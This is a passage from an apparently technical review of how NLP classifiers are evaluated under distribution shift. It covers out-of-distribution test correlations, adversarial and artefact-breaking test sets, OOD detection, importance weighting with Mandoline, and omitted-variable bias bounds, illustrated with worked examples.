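Different label proportions could also explain why scores can rise on Civil Comments while falling on AdvCivil. T0-3B, without any further training, scored 10.6% on Civil Comments and 80.9% on AdvCivil. LLaMA-7B, with examples in its prompt, scored 89.7% and 20.2%. On each dataset, the two models' scores add up to about 100%, as they would if one model nearly always answered "toxic" and the other nearly always answered "not toxic". In that case, about 10% of Civil Comments and 80% of AdvCivil are toxic. A model that learns to answer "not toxic" more often would then score higher on Civil Comments and lower on AdvCivil,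 even if its ability to recognise toxicity stayed the same.

### Partial OOD correlation

Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, tried to remove the effect of general ability. They fine-tuned a model, saved it at several points (checkpoints), and scored each checkpoint in distribution and on several OOD sets. For each OOD set d, they fitted a function f_d that predicts the OOD score from the in-distribution score. The residual at checkpoint t is the actual score minus the predicted one:

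e_d(t) = s_d(t) − f_d(s_ID(t))

The partial OOD correlation is the correlation between the residuals for two OOD sets:

ρ(d₁, d₂) = corr(e_d₁, e_d₂)

The correlation between the residuals is positive if checkpoints that do unexpectedly well on one set also tend to do unexpectedly well on the other. In the invented example below, the best-fitting line predicts a score 10 points below the in-distribution score on set A and 20 points below it on set B. Residuals are in brackets.

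| Checkpoint | In distribution | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 52 (+2) | 38 (−2) |
| 2 | 70 | 58 (−2) | 52 (+2) |
| 3 | 80 | 68 (−2) | 62 (+2) |
| 4 | 90 | 82 (+2) | 68 (−2) |

The raw correlation between scores on A and B is 0.94, but the partial correlation is −1. Both scores rise as the model improves, but whenever the model does better than expected on one set, it does worse than expected on the other.

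Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned four OPT models from 2022 (2.7 to 30 billion parameters) and three OLMo 2 models (7 to 32 billion), each on at most 128 examples from SNLI or MultiNLI. They tested the models on seven OOD sets: WNLI, SciTail, RTE, HANS, ANLI, PAWS, and whichever of SNLI and MultiNLI they had not used for training. They removed neutral examples, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The main results come from three runs with 128 examples.

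Boglioni and colleagues found no stable relationship between results on different out-of-distribution test sets. Results on two sets could have a strong positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and the correlations did not strengthen with model size. They conclude that researchers should use several out-of-distribution sets before making claims about generalisation.

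The accuracy scores support this advice more directly than the correlations do. These are averages for the largest models after training on SNLI.

| Test set | OPT-30B | OLMo 2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in distribution) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MultiNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail (science exams) | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| RTE | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| WNLI (what a pronoun refers to) | 52.0% | 73.9% |
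| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

OPT-30B seems to generalise well if it is tested only on MultiNLI, but seems to have learned almost nothing if it is tested only on PAWS, which uses reordered words. The two models have similar SNLI scores, but OPT-30B scores 16 points higher on SciTail and 20 points lower on PAWS. These gaps are much larger than the variation between runs.

### Are the changing signs real?

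The correlations themselves are harder to interpret. After training on SNLI, every OPT model scored within about 3 points of chance on WNLI, ANLI and PAWS. If a model's ability on a test set never really changes, its residuals there are mostly noise. Let r₁ and r₂ be the shares of the variance in two sets' residuals that reflect real changes in ability. If the noise in the two sets is independent, then

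measured correlation = true correlation × √(r₁ × r₂)

If r₁ is 0.8 and r₂ is 0.2, a true correlation of 0.9 will appear as 0.36.

Noise of this kind explains weak correlations, but not strong ones with opposite signs. Those could arise because there are few independent observations, since neighbouring checkpoints from one run are nearly the same model and there are only three runs. After training on MultiNLI, OLMo 2 32B averaged 81.8% on SNLI, with a reported spread of 24.8 points across runs.

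A changing preference for one answer could also produce strong correlations. Suppose a model ignores the text but answers "yes" more often at some checkpoints than at others. When it answers "yes" more often, its accuracy will rise on sets where most pairs are entailments and fall on sets where most are not, so the sign of the correlation between two sets will depend on their label proportions. Separate accuracy scores for each label, like those McCoy and colleagues gave for HANS, would help rule this out.

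Removing neutral examples may have added to the problem. RTE and HANS have only two labels, and their "non-entailment" label includes pairs that would otherwise be neutral. The models had trained only on entailments and contradictions, so they had no examples of how to label such pairs.

Boglioni and colleagues' results may also be specific to training on very few examples. After training on 128 MultiNLI examples, OLMo 2 13B reached only 61.2% on MultiNLI, well below the smaller 7B model's 75.1%. Awadalla and colleagues found that the effective robustness of GPT models fell as the number of training examples rose from 16 to 1,024. Models with full fine-tuning, or with only a prompt, might therefore behave differently. The study also compares checkpoints of the same model, but a tester choosing between models needs to know whether the model with the larger residual on one test also has the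 larger residual on another.

The evidence is good enough to reject the idea that one OOD score can stand for all the others, but not to rule out a general pattern, especially for today's leading models, which are much larger than those tested.

### Training changes that help on one test and hurt on another

Another way to study the question is to change how a model is trained and see which scores change together. Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022) did this in *Generalized but not Robust?* for several methods, including AFLite, the filter that discards examples simple classifiers can classify easily. They kept only 10% of the training data. The data came from SNLI for NLI and from Natural Questions, a set of Google searches with Wikipedia passages, for reading comprehension. The last row gives scores on in-distribution test items with word and character edits.

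| | NLI, full data | NLI, filtered | Reading, full data | Reading, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In distribution | 89.6% | 62.6% | 63.8% | 49.6% |
| OOD sets, average | 61.7% | 65.8% | 32.9% | 21.4% |
| Edited items, average | 79.7% | 64.3% | 59.5% | 47.4% |

On NLI, filtering raised the OOD average by 4 points and lowered the score on edited items by 15. The whole OOD gain came from the three parts of HANS, a test aimed at word overlap, where scores rose by 6, 18 and 17 points. The average of the other seven OOD scores hardly changed, so filtering did not help on OOD text in general.

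Gokhale and colleagues conclude that filtering significantly harms adversarial robustness, but the reading-comprehension scores suggest that the filtered model was mostly less accurate rather than less robust. It lost 2.2 points when the questions were edited, while the model trained on the full data lost 4.2.

In the NLI comparison, the filtered model apparently did better on edited items (64.3%) than on unedited ones (62.6%). But 62.6% is exactly what Le Bras and colleagues reported for RoBERTa on their filtered evaluation data. If Gokhale and colleagues reused that figure, it was measured on a harder test than the 89.6% beside it, and the table does not show how much accuracy the filtered model lost on ordinary SNLI.

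Adding training data from other datasets improved both kinds of score, but by very different amounts. In reading comprehension, the OOD average rose by 9.8 points, while the score on edited questions rose by only 1.4. Gokhale and colleagues also report a positive correlation between OOD accuracy and adversarial robustness, but they measured it on images of digits while increasing the amount of training data. Partial correlations are meant to correct raw correlations like this one, because more data makes a model better in general.

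Training on adversarial examples has mixed effects too. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, one such method, FreeLB, raised T5's score on AdvCivil from 57.5% to 63.6%, but lowered its scores on Civil Comments and the two other toxicity sets by about 1 to 2 points. A greater tendency to answer "toxic" could explain at least the gain on AdvCivil and the loss on Civil Comments. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) builds on an earlier finding that adversarial training can make models less robust to distribution shift, but it studies small numerical changes to inputs, not edits to text.

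Li and colleagues recommend a benchmark that covers adversarial perturbation, domain shift and dataset artefacts. They suggest including saved adversarial examples made against another model, so that every part can be scored by accuracy, rather than some parts by accuracy and others by attack success rate.

### Detecting unfamiliar text

Methods for detecting OOD text also work better on some kinds of shift than on others. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* compared two methods. The first flags a text if a RoBERTa classifier assigns a low probability to the label it ranks as most likely. The second flags a text if a GPT-2 model, fine-tuned on the training texts, assigns the text a low probability. This probability is a density estimate, meaning an estimate of how common such a text would be in the training distribution.

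The two methods respond to different features. If background features b and semantic features s are independent given the label, then

P(y | x) ∝ P(b | y) × P(s | y) × P(y)

Background features b, such as style and genre, have the same distribution for every label y, so P(b | y) cancels out when calculating the probability of each label. An ideal classifier's confidence therefore doesn't depend on these features, but the probability of the whole text does.

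The table gives each method's AUROC for telling OOD texts from in-distribution ones, where guessing gives 0.5.

| Training data → new data | Improbable text | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| SST → IMDb | 0.979 | 0.662 |
| SNLI → MultiNLI | 0.967 | 0.756 |
| Five news categories → other categories | 0.602 | 0.789 |
| IMDb → counterfactual IMDb | 0.535 | 0.637 |
| MultiNLI → HANS | 0.983 | 0.550 |
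| MultiNLI → number problems | 0.275 | 0.758 |
| MultiNLI → antonym pairs | 0.045 | 0.553 |

The density estimate did better than classifier confidence on 11 of 12 pairs of datasets that differed mainly in background features, but worse on both pairs in which the new data contained unseen classes, such as the news categories above.

However, unfamiliar text is not always difficult. A classifier trained on SST scored 93.8% on SST and 94.4% on Yelp reviews. The density estimate distinguished the two datasets almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.987, so rejecting everything it flagged would have excluded many reviews that the classifier could label correctly. Classifier confidence distinguished them with an AUROC of only 0.575, partly because the classifier was often right to be confident.

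Both methods can fail on challenge data. The density estimate easily separated the template sentences in HANS from MultiNLI, but it rated antonym pairs as more ordinary than real MultiNLI pairs because they repeat nearly the whole premise, with one word replaced by its opposite. Classifier confidence was little better than guessing on either set. A simple classifier trained on word counts from MultiNLI and the challenge sets had an AUROC of at least 0.97 on each set, so the differences were easy to detect after training on examples of the new data.

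## What does each construction assume about deployment?

A tester who uses a test score to forecast how often a model will fail in use is assuming something about the texts it will meet there. Let Q be the deployment distribution, and let ℓ be the loss, 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The quantity to forecast is the error rate of the model f under Q:

R_Q(f) = E_(x,y)∼Q [ℓ(f(x), y)]

A test set drawn from another distribution T estimates R_T(f) instead. The two error rates can be equal even if Q and T differ, but the tester needs a reason to expect that, and the reason differs for each family of test set.

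### The deployment that each family implies

An adversarial attack measures

R_attack(f) = E_(x,y)∼P [max_(x′∈S(x)) ℓ(f(x′), y)]

where P is the distribution of the original texts and S(x) is the set of permitted edits to x. This equals R_Q(f) if every input starts out as a text from P and someone then makes the most damaging permitted edit to it. That person must want the model to fail and must be able to query it, or a similar model, many times.

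Very few deployments face an attacker on every input. If attackers write a share a of the inputs and the rest come from P, the error rate is (1 − a) R_P(f) + a R_attack(f). Testing on random typos doesn't assume an attacker, because it averages the error over possible edits instead of taking the maximum.

The choice of permitted edits also assumes something about the text a model will receive in deployment. Li and colleagues warn that attacks can produce text that rarely occurs in reality, especially gradient-based attacks that don't check for naturalness. Allowing only synonym swaps gives more natural text but misses some of the worst cases.

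A cross-domain split measures R_D(f) for a target domain D. The simplest assumption is that Q is close to D, as when a company trains a model on film reviews and plans to use it on book reviews. But researchers often have no specific deployment in mind and treat D as a stand-in for unfamiliar text in general. They then assume that a model losing little accuracy on D will also lose little elsewhere. The unstable correlations that Boglioni and colleagues found between OOD sets are evidence against this assumption. Yu and colleagues also point out that one model can hardly handle every kind of shift at once, even if each is manageable.

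An artefact-breaking set changes how the artefact b relates to the label y. In a balanced set, b is independent of y, so Q(b | y) = Q(b). FEVER-Symmetric does this for the wording of claims. In a reversed set, such as HypoNLI, b points to the wrong label. A balanced set forecasts performance in deployment well if the artefact comes entirely from how people made the training data and has no counterpart in use. A reversed set is harder to match to a deployment, unless someone is reversing the artefact on purpose.

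### Two classifiers and four tests

Suppose a publisher wants software to check whether a source passage supports a claim. Half the claims are supported. In the training data, supported claims usually share most of their words with the passage and unsupported ones usually don't, so word overlap agrees with the label in 90% of cases. Classifier A uses only word overlap. Classifier B ignores it and is right 85% of the time, whether or not the overlap is misleading.

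If overlap agrees with the label in a fraction q of deployment cases, A's accuracy is q, so A is better than B only if q is above 0.85.

| Test | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out text from the training source | 90% | 85% |
| Balanced set | 50% | 85% |
| Reversed set | 0% | 85% |
| Attack that can reverse the overlap in 60% of cases | 36% | 85% |

In the last row, A gets 90% of cases right before the attack, and the attacker reverses the overlap in 60% of those, which leaves 0.9 × 0.4, or 36%. B stays at 85% only because these edits change nothing that B uses. An attacker allowed different edits might lower B's accuracy more than A's.

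B scores higher than A on three of the four tests, but none of them measures q in deployment. If the publisher's readers submit claims that reuse the passage's words whether or not the passage supports them, q might be about 0.5, and the balanced set would predict performance in deployment well. If q is 0.88, A scores 3 points higher than B in deployment, although it scores 35 points lower on the balanced set. On a cross-domain test, A's score would equal q in that domain, which could be high in news and low in fiction.

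If attackers write a share a of the cases and q is otherwise 0.9, A's accuracy is 0.9 − 0.54a. It falls below B's once attackers write more than about 9% of the cases.

The publisher could estimate q by labelling a random sample of real cases. With 400 cases and q near 0.85, the 95% margin of error is about 3.5 points, which is enough to rule out 0.5 but not 0.83. The publisher could also use these labels to measure both classifiers' accuracy directly. Without any information about q, B is the safer choice, because A can beat it by at most 15 points but can trail it by up to 85.

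| Test | Implied deployment | Fitting use | Typical misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial attack | Familiar texts, each edited to make this model fail | Security testing, where somebody gains from an error | Treating the success rate as the failure rate for ordinary users |
| Cross-domain split | Text like that of the target domain | Checking a planned move to that domain | Treating one new domain as a sample of all the others |
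| Balanced artefact set | The artefact carries no information about the label | Finding out whether a model relies on the artefact | Treating the score as accuracy in use |
| Reversed artefact set | The artefact points to the wrong label | Exposing reliance that average scores hide | Treating a score below chance as proof that the model has learned nothing else |

### Importance weighting

A tester who has labelled examples from P and only unlabelled texts from deployment can sometimes correct the estimate. Yu and colleagues call this OOD performance prediction, to distinguish it from testing on labelled OOD data. The standard method is importance weighting, which counts each labelled example more if texts like it are more common in deployment:

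R_Q(f) = E_(x,y)∼P [(q(x) / p(x)) · ℓ(f(x), y)]

Here p(x) and q(x) are the densities of the input x under P and Q, so q(x) is not the share q from the example above.

Suppose 80% of the labelled claims are short and 20% are long, while in deployment 40% are short and 60% are long. The weights are 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for short claims and 0.6/0.2 = 3 for long ones. If the model errs on 10% of short claims and 30% of long ones, its unweighted error rate is 14%. The weighted rate is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 3 × 0.3, or 22%, which is the rate to expect in deployment. Weighting also makes the estimate noisier. By a common rule of thumb, 1,000 examples with these weights are about as informative as 500 unweighted ones.

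The formula holds under two conditions. First, any text that can occur in deployment must also be able to occur in the labelled data (overlapping support). If the labelled examples included no long claims, no weight could make up for their absence. Second, the probability of a label given the text, P(y | x), must be the same in both distributions.

The first condition is hard to meet for text, because almost every text is unique and the tester has to estimate the ratio q(x)/p(x) from features. One way is to train a classifier to distinguish deployment texts from labelled ones and convert its probabilities into weights. *Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) explains why this often fails. With many features, a few examples can get very large weights. The method can also fail because of a difference that doesn't affect accuracy. For example, if every deployment text ends with a footer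 that no labelled text has, the two sets do not overlap, even if the model ignores footers.

Chen and colleagues solve this by weighting on a few properties that the tester thinks matter. The tester writes "slicing functions", short programs that return yes or no for each text, depending, for example, on whether it contains "not". The weights then depend only on how common each combination of results is in the two sets. To predict eight models' accuracy on MultiNLI from labelled SNLI data, they used slices based on each model's predictions and its uncertainty.

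| Method | Average error, in points | Largest error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 6.2 | 15.6 |
| Weights from a classifier | 5.5 | 17.9 |
| Mandoline | 3.6 | 5.9 |

When Chen and colleagues merged the neutral and contradiction labels, all three standard weighting methods they tried were less accurate than no adjustment. Mandoline's average error was 1.6 points, compared with 3.0 without adjustment. It ranked the eight models correctly except for the top three. The reported rank correlation of 0.786 corresponds to three wrongly ordered pairs out of 28, so Mandoline must have reversed the order of those three. Their true scores were within a point of each other, so choosing the wrong one would have made little difference.

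HANS was much harder because only 1.7% of SNLI's high-overlap pairs are non-entailments, compared with half of the pairs in HANS. To imitate HANS, the weighting method would have to give each of those rare pairs about 58 times the weight of an entailed one, and distinguish the two kinds by their text. Chen and colleagues therefore moved 1% of HANS into the labelled data. Even then, a slice for word overlap alone left an average error of 16.9 points. Slices for negation, sentence structure and model uncertainty reduced it to 5.9.

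Adding a classifier that could perfectly pick out the HANS pairs in the labelled data reduced the error to 0.6 points. But with such a classifier, the method is close to testing the model on a few hundred labelled HANS pairs, which needs no weighting.

In *Importance Sampling is All You Need*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used importance weighting to predict how four CodeLlama models would score on a new code-writing benchmark from their results on an old one. Across nine benchmarks, the average error was 2.15% for pass@1, the share of problems a model solves at the first attempt. They argue that the distribution of prompts determines a model's expected score if the model and the scoring stay fixed. However, two benchmarks can differ in how strictly they test the same program, and a program that passes one set of tests may fail another, which would break the condition of unchanged labels.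 Shi and colleagues also prove that the estimate is unbiased if the supports overlap, but in practice they cap extreme weights, which makes the estimate steadier and usually introduces some bias.

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, apply the weights to a single chosen property z, such as the difficulty level of a mathematics problem. If hard questions are twice as common among users' questions as in the benchmark, each hard question counts double. Using a single property keeps the weights manageable, but it assumes that a model is as accurate on users' hard questions as on the benchmark's. Zhang and colleagues derive the deployment-weighted score, but their experiments test only their method for estimating accuracy at each value of z.

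Checking the second condition requires labels from deployment, which the tester usually lacks. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), most research on estimating performance without labels makes strong assumptions about where the change comes from. In practice, the population can change while faults also appear in the data.

### What the weights leave out

Suppose the publisher weights its labelled cases by word overlap alone. Half the cases have high overlap in training, and if q is 0.5 in deployment, half do there too. Every weight is then 1, so A's estimated error rate stays at 10%. Its true error rate in deployment is 50%, because overlap no longer indicates the label.

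In *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026), Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael call this kind of error omitted variable bias and distinguish two sources. Some relevant variables are outside the text, such as who wrote it or who labelled it. Others are in the text, where a human reader could see them, but are lost when a program turns the text X into a list of numbers h(X), so the weights cannot reflect them.

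The method they study combines a weight α with a second model g, which predicts the loss:

L = E_P [α · (ℓ − g)] + E_Q [g]

The last term is the predicted loss on deployment texts, and the first term uses the labelled examples to correct g's errors. This estimate is called doubly robust because it is right if either α or g is right. If both are based only on h(X), both can be wrong in the same way. Extending earlier work on causal estimates, Lin and colleagues bound the resulting error:

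|L_short − L_full| ≤ ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν

L_short uses only h(X), and L_full uses the whole text and the outside variables. The symbols mean the following:

- **σ** is the typical size of g's error: σ² = E_P[(ℓ − g)²].
- **ν** measures how far apart the two distributions appear to be: ν² = E_P[α²], which is 1 if they look identical in h(X).
- **C_Y** measures how much better g would be with the omitted variables. C_Y² is the share of g's squared error that they would remove.
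- **C_D** measures how much the omitted variables would change the weights. C_D² is the proportional increase in E_P[α²].
- **ρ** is the correlation between what is missing from g and what is missing from α.

The tester can estimate σ and ν from the data but has to assume a value for the product of the other three.

For classifier A, g predicts a loss of 0.1 for every case, so σ is 0.3 and ν is 1. The omitted variable is whether overlap agrees with the label. Weights that used it would be 0.5/0.9 where they agree and 0.5/0.1 where they don't, so C_D is 4/3. The omitted variable completely determines A's loss, so C_Y and ρ are both 1. The bound is 4/3 × 0.3 = 0.4, which equals the difference between the estimated error of 0.1 and the true error of 0.5.

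A tester who did not know this and assumed a product of 0.5 instead of 4/3 would calculate a worst-case error of 0.25, half the true figure. The result is a worst case only if the assumed value is high enough. Lin and colleagues suggest choosing this value by leaving out known features and measuring how much they matter. This is a sensible starting point, but the value could still be too low if an unknown variable matters more than the known ones.

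In their main experiment, Lin and colleagues predicted GPT-4.1's performance on MATH-Perturb, a set of altered competition problems, from its results on the original MATH problems. The original reasoning still solves the problems in the Simple version but not those in the Hard version. The doubly robust estimate overestimated performance on both versions, and by more on Hard. They then used the correct answers to find the value of ρC_YC_D at which the bound matched GPT-4.1's true performance. This value was larger for Hard, as they had expected.

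Lin and colleagues repeated this with six ways of representing the problems, from word lists to GPT-4.1 itself. On Hard, GPT-4.1 needed the smallest allowance for omitted variables. Most of the other representations had a ν² close to 1, so they showed almost no difference between problems that require different reasoning. One word list produced a negative ν², which is impossible for an average of squares. They interpret this as a possible sign that the two sets barely overlap.

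The bound was adjusted until it matched the true performance, so the match is not a successful prediction. The experiment shows that the omission was large, but it does not show that a tester could have known its size without the answers.

Lin and colleagues also trained models to minimise the worst-case loss. In one experiment, they built artificial labels for Amazon reviews from ten known features and hid some of them from the model. The advantage over ordinary doubly robust training grew with the strength of the hidden features. On two real datasets, accounting for omitted variables improved results up to a point and then made them worse. The best value of ρC_YC_D was about 0.8 for emotion ratings and about 0.06 for hate speech, so a single default would not have suited both. The models were linear and used simple text features, so the results may not carry over to training a large language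 model.

### Tests that represent no deployment

A test can also be useful without resembling any deployment. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes several kinds of stress test, including shifted performance evaluations, which measure average performance under a new distribution, and contrastive evaluations, which change one input in a particular way and check whether the output changes unexpectedly.

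A contrastive evaluation is diagnostic and needs no deployment distribution. If the publisher rewords a supported claim so that it shares few words with the passage, A changes its answer. A few pairs of original and reworded claims can show that A relies on word overlap, but they can't show how often this causes errors in deployment, which depends on q.

In *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* (2021), Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues argue that measuring errors against a reference distribution discourages developers from looking for rare cases with severe effects. Software engineers, by contrast, have long tested programs under extreme conditions, even if those conditions rarely occur.

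Random sampling is a poor way to find rare failures. If a model makes a disastrous error once in 100,000 uses, a random sample of 10,000 cases has about a 90% chance of missing it. A tester would need about 300,000 labelled cases to have a 95% chance of including at least one such error.

Li and colleagues identify three situations in which robustness to rare and unnatural text clearly matters: when errors can be devastating, when nobody can foresee how people will use the model, and when attackers are motivated to search for weaknesses. As an example of unforeseeable use, they cite the arrest of a man after Facebook translated his Arabic post saying "good morning" as a call to attack.

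The opposing argument concerns comparing models. Bowman and Dahl argue that a clear improvement on a benchmark should carry over to any other reasonable test of the same task and domain. A benchmark built from known weaknesses doesn't meet this standard, because experts tend to write examples of the phenomena that researchers already study. Such examples are useful for diagnosing a particular failure but give a distorted picture of the whole task.

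Some evidence from image classifiers suggests that stress tests predict the effects of real changes poorly. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) compared how standard image perturbations and real changes in scanner and patient sex affected chest X-ray classifiers. Performance improved on one type of scanner, but the perturbations did not show this. Tests that simulated the particular change came closer to the real effect in every case.

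Representative sampling has its own difficulties. Bowman and Dahl point out that for tasks such as NLI there is often no natural collection of text pairs to sample from. Where real questions exist, they come from a particular product's users, who ask only what they think it can answer. Such a sample is too narrow for measuring language understanding in general. It represents the right population for the company that runs the product, at least until a better model encourages people to ask harder questions and Q changes.

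Which kind of test to use therefore depends on the decision the publisher has to make. To choose between A and B, the publisher should label a random sample of its own cases and pick the classifier that makes fewer errors on them. But if accepting a false claim about a living person could lead to a lawsuit, a low average error rate is not enough. The publisher should also write false claims of this kind to test the classifier, including some that reuse nearly every word of the passage.
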